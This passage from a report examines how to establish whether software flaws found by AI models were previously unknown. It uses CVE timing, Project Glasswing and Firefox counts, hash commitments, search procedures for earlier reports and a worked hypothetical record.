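A forward-looking test can't measure how many flaws a model misses, because nobody knows how many the program contains.

### New CVE records and duplicate reports

The organisation that assigns a CVE identifier does not certify that the flaw was previously unknown, and several people may have reported it by the time the record appears.

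Anthropic reported CVE-2026-28386, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, before it was made public, but the maintainers had already known of it for 63 days. Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, writes that AISLE reported the flaw on 6 January 2026 and that Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it independently on 10 March. OpenSSL published the record on 7 April. Fort works for AISLE and uses the case to promote its product, but he takes the dates from OpenSSL's advisory. He also suggests that Gaynor probably used Mythos Preview, but this is a guess.

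People also rediscover flaws that AI systems have reported. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026) mentions a human researcher who reported one of AISLE's OpenSSL flaws 33 days after the company did.

Different models sometimes report the same issue. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security company Echo ran three models on the same three open-source projects and reduced 446 raw findings to 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three, so more than one model found 21 of the 121 issues (17%). Teams that use the same model would probably have more findings in common.

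### CyberGym's live findings

Some of the inputs that agents wrote to reproduce CyberGym's known flaws also crashed the latest version of the program, which suggested a flaw that nobody had repaired. In an early version of the paper, the researchers counted 17 unique flaws of this kind and judged 15 to be new. Someone had already disclosed the other two, so a crash in the latest version shows that a flaw is still there but not that it is new.

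In the final paper, Wang and colleagues report ten previously unknown flaws found by accident in this way. They then had agents search 431 open-source projects without giving the agents a description of any flaw, and report that this found another 25. These add up to 35, but the paper gives the total as 34.

CyberGym detected the flaws with sanitizers, tools that stop a program and print a report when it misuses memory. Its researchers analysed the crashing inputs and reported all the zero-days to the maintainers, who had patched ten by the time of writing. Four had received CVE identifiers. The patches are good evidence that those ten flaws were real, but weaker evidence that they were new, because maintainers may patch a flaw that somebody else reported first. CyberGym's projects use OSS-Fuzz, which keeps its reports private at first, so a public search could miss an earlier report of the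 same crash.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with Mythos Preview, working with about 50 partner organisations and scanning open-source projects itself. Carlini and colleagues write that they put the program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. Claude ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and each agent focused on a different file. They report that the model found almost all the flaws without further human help.

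The counts for the open-source scans measure several different things. The table's 22 May figures come from Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) and a copy of that day's dashboard in a mailing-list archive hosted by Openwall (2026). The later column comes from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard as updated on 2 November, which also covers other Claude models.

| Count | May | November |
|---|---|---|
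| Raw findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings that reviewers assessed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Findings that they confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |
| CVE records or GitHub advisories | 88 findings had one | 733 identifiers |

The May figures for assessed and confirmed findings cover only those that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic sends some reports without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, so the reported findings are not a subset of the confirmed ones. In November, such reports made up 3,225 of the 5,087.

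The security company VulnCheck counted published CVE records instead. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, gives its figures for the first half of 2026 as more than 23,000 Glasswing findings and 126 published CVEs, or about one record for every 180 findings. Reviewers had not looked at most of the other findings, many of the rest were waiting for a fix, and some maintainers repair flaws without requesting a record, so the low ratio doesn't show that the findings without records were wrong. The count also depends on how someone reads the credits. In an April search, VulnCheck found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic, 40 that credited its researchers and one that explicitly named Glasswing.

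None of these figures counts new flaws. Anthropic's true-positive rate, 94.2% in November, includes real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers will not fix. Anthropic says it often learns of an earlier report only when the maintainers reply. Its "acknowledged" figure, 3,635, includes replies of any kind, so it doesn't measure confirmed flaws either.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company marks a finding "duplicate" if it matches another of its own findings and "withdrawn" if it matches an issue that others already knew about. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 245 withdrawn findings and two duplicates in Anthropic's public list. The 245 withdrawals can't be used to tell how many flaws were already known, because Anthropic also withdraws findings for unrelated reasons, such as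 an edit to the text. In November, Anthropic lowered its total of reported findings after discovering that many repeated its own earlier ones.

Anthropic checks whether a fix already exists before it reports a confirmed flaw. Garrity, of VulnCheck, still found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier article, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he suggested that maintainers may have found such flaws themselves or heard about them from other researchers. The flaws were not new to the maintainers by the time Anthropic reported them, but the model may still have found some of them first, since Anthropic can hold a finding for weeks before reporting it. An outsider would need a reliable date for the model's output to tell whether it did.

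The maintainers' verdict can also differ from the reviewers'. Garrity describes five reported findings in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers confirmed one as a vulnerability, while three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. One project isn't enough to estimate a general error rate, but this case shows why the maintainers need to make the final judgment.

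In May, Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details. Anthropic now publishes a page for each flaw whose disclosure period has ended, which meets part of this criticism, but his complaint still holds for most of the findings, which remain private.

### Mozilla's 271 Firefox flaws

Mozilla's evidence is better on one point, because Mozilla maintains Firefox and can check its own private reports. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a system that finds possible bugs, builds test cases to reproduce them and compares them with known issues before engineers fix them. Mozilla attributes 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150 to Mythos Preview. It does not say how many duplicates it removed, or mention searching for public descriptions outside its own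 records. Mozilla therefore probably did not know about these 271 bugs, but some may already have been described publicly.

Mozilla's engineers also gave the model a lot of guidance. They watched early runs and adjusted the instructions, then used human judgement and automated signals to choose which files and functions to search. In the basic instruction, they told the model that the chosen code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug. The 271 bugs show what the model can find as part of this system, but not how it would do if someone simply gave it the whole browser.

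CVE records are a poor way to count these bugs. Mozilla groups internally reported bugs under shared records, and it issued three such records for Firefox 150, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is higher than the 271 found with Mythos Preview because Mozilla also found bugs with other models, by fuzzing and by hand. On Anthropic's dashboard, by contrast, at least four findings have two CVE records each.

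Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases, so the 271 leaves out some of the model's finds.

### Proving that a report existed

A finder could prove priority by publishing the report immediately, but that would expose users before a fix is ready. The finder can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the report, which is a short value computed from its text. Nobody can feasibly recover the report from the hash or write a different report with the same hash. Once the fix is out, the finder publishes the report, and anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches. If the report is short enough to guess, the finder should add a long random number to it before computing the hash.

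Carlini and colleagues published such hashes in April 2026 for flaws and exploits that they could not yet describe. Anthropic has since built a public ledger, which held 7,349 entries in November. Each hash covers a document whose fields include the project, the version and location of the code, the technical details and the discovery time.

A matching hash proves the document existed by the time the hash became public. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, that a model found it, or that nobody reported it earlier. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their hashes could be empty. Someone could also publish hashes of a thousand guesses and later reveal only the right ones. Anthropic has promised never to remove a hash, which helps because outsiders can count the entries it has not revealed.

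The proof also depends on when the hash was published. Anthropic takes the commitment dates in its ledger from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. The record for an OpenSSL flaw, CVE-2026-45447, shows how much this can matter. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's page for that finding, *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2 · openssl/openssl*.

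| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose date |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March | Claude finds the flaw | Anthropic |
| 27 April | OpenSSL receives the report | OpenSSL |
| 28 May | Anthropic commits to the hash, and OpenSSL receives the report | Anthropic |
| 8 June | OpenSSL releases the patch | Anthropic |
| 17 August | Anthropic reveals the finding | Anthropic |

OpenSSL (2026) dates the report a month earlier than Anthropic does. OpenSSL's advisory credits Thai Duong of the security firm Calif, working with Claude and Anthropic, so both dates probably refer to the same finding. If OpenSSL's date is right, the hash dates from after the report.

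Outsiders may have had to wait much longer to see the hash. According to Garrity, Anthropic launched the ledger on 22 May and did not update it until about the end of August. If so, the hash became public more than two months after the patch, when anyone could have written the document it was computed from. For this flaw, OpenSSL's own record of the report is much better evidence than the hash.

The document behind the hash also leaves the code version blank, and Anthropic's format has no field for the model's version, the instructions or the transcript. The page credits only "Claude". Another Anthropic page, *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, names Mythos Preview, but according to that page, the model found the flaw by reading the code and nobody had yet reproduced it by running the program.

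A finder can avoid most of these problems by hashing the whole record, including the transcript, and posting the hash to a public mailing list on the same day. Copies of the message in other people's archives then establish the date.

### Searching for an earlier trace

A hash can't show whether a flaw was reported earlier, so someone has to search for earlier reports. The steps below start from the code because early writing about a flaw may not include the word "vulnerability" or any identifier.

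1. List the search terms. These include the names of the file and function, former names for both, the error message from a crash, and a few distinctive lines of the faulty code.
2. Search the project's tracker, including closed and rejected reports. Note when each report became public as well as when someone filed it.
3. Read the history of the faulty lines in every branch, including unreleased ones, and look for changes that would have removed the flaw.
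4. Search mailing lists, forums and question sites for the symptoms as well as the cause.
5. Search distributors' trackers, their own patches and the public advisory databases.
6. Search for the distinctive lines in forks and in programs that may share the code, and check whether anyone has repaired them there.
7. Use web archives and mirrors to date pages that someone has since edited or deleted.
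8. Ask the maintainers, and any coordination centre or testing service that works with them, whether they hold private reports and when they received them.

The searcher should write down where they looked, which terms they used and when, even if they find nothing. A second person who has not seen the results can then repeat the search.

A small example of step 3 comes from a mailing list archived by Openwall (2026). In February 2026, after Anthropic posted about zero-days that Claude had found, a reader of the post wrote to the list about flaws that seemed to have no CVE record. He traced three to public fix commits in the smart-card software OpenSC, the image library cgif and the document program Ghostscript. The Ghostscript commit cited a bug report that the public could not open, and its fix was not yet in any release.

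An unsuccessful search lowers the chance of an earlier report but cannot bring it to zero. Suppose that 12% of such finds have an earlier public report, which is about the share in CyberGym's early version, and that a careful search turns up 80% of those reports. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that one exists is

(0.12 × 0.20) / (0.12 × 0.20 + 0.88) ≈ 0.03

A quick search that turns up only 30% of earlier reports would leave it at about 9%.

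### A completed record

In a hypothetical case, evaluators test a model on an open-source library that reads calendar files. They keep this record for one of the flaws the model finds.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | An open-weight model. A university has held the hash of its weights since 2 March. |
| Code version | The library's latest commit on 14 September. The faulty lines date from 2017. |
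| Output time | 15 September, 03:12 UTC. The evaluators posted a hash of the report and transcript to a public mailing list at 09:00. |
| Network access | None. A separate machine monitored the connection and saw no traffic. |
| Human hints | The evaluators assigned one file to each of 40 sessions and used the same instruction every time. They did not suggest a type of flaw. |
| All reports from the test | Six. The maintainers judged two to be vulnerabilities, one to be an ordinary bug and three to be wrong. |
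| Search results | Nothing in the tracker, mailing lists, distributors' records or web archives. One fork rewrote the function on 20 May, which removed the flaw. Its commit message does not mention security. |
| Maintainers' reply | 22 September. The flaw is real, their private tracker holds no earlier report, and they did not know about the fork's change. |
| Later events | The maintainers released a fix on 3 October, and the CVE record appeared on 19 October. |

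The maintainers' reply is good evidence that they did not know of the flaw. It is less clear that the flaw was undisclosed. Nobody seems to have described it in public, but the fork's repaired code had been available for 118 days when the model ran. The first public trace is therefore earlier than the output, and the ordering L < O < F fails.

The archived weights date from 2 March, 79 days before the fork's change, so the model cannot have trained on that change. The model also had no network access, and the evaluators can check the container for a copy of the fork. Unless the search missed an older trace of the flaw, the model found it without having seen a report or fix. The flaw is a missing check on the length of an entry, a familiar type of mistake, so the model may well have learned from similar flaws elsewhere.

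The evaluators could not rule out that a commercial model released in August with a stated cutoff of 31 March had been trained on the fork's commit, although the flaw would pass the usual check.
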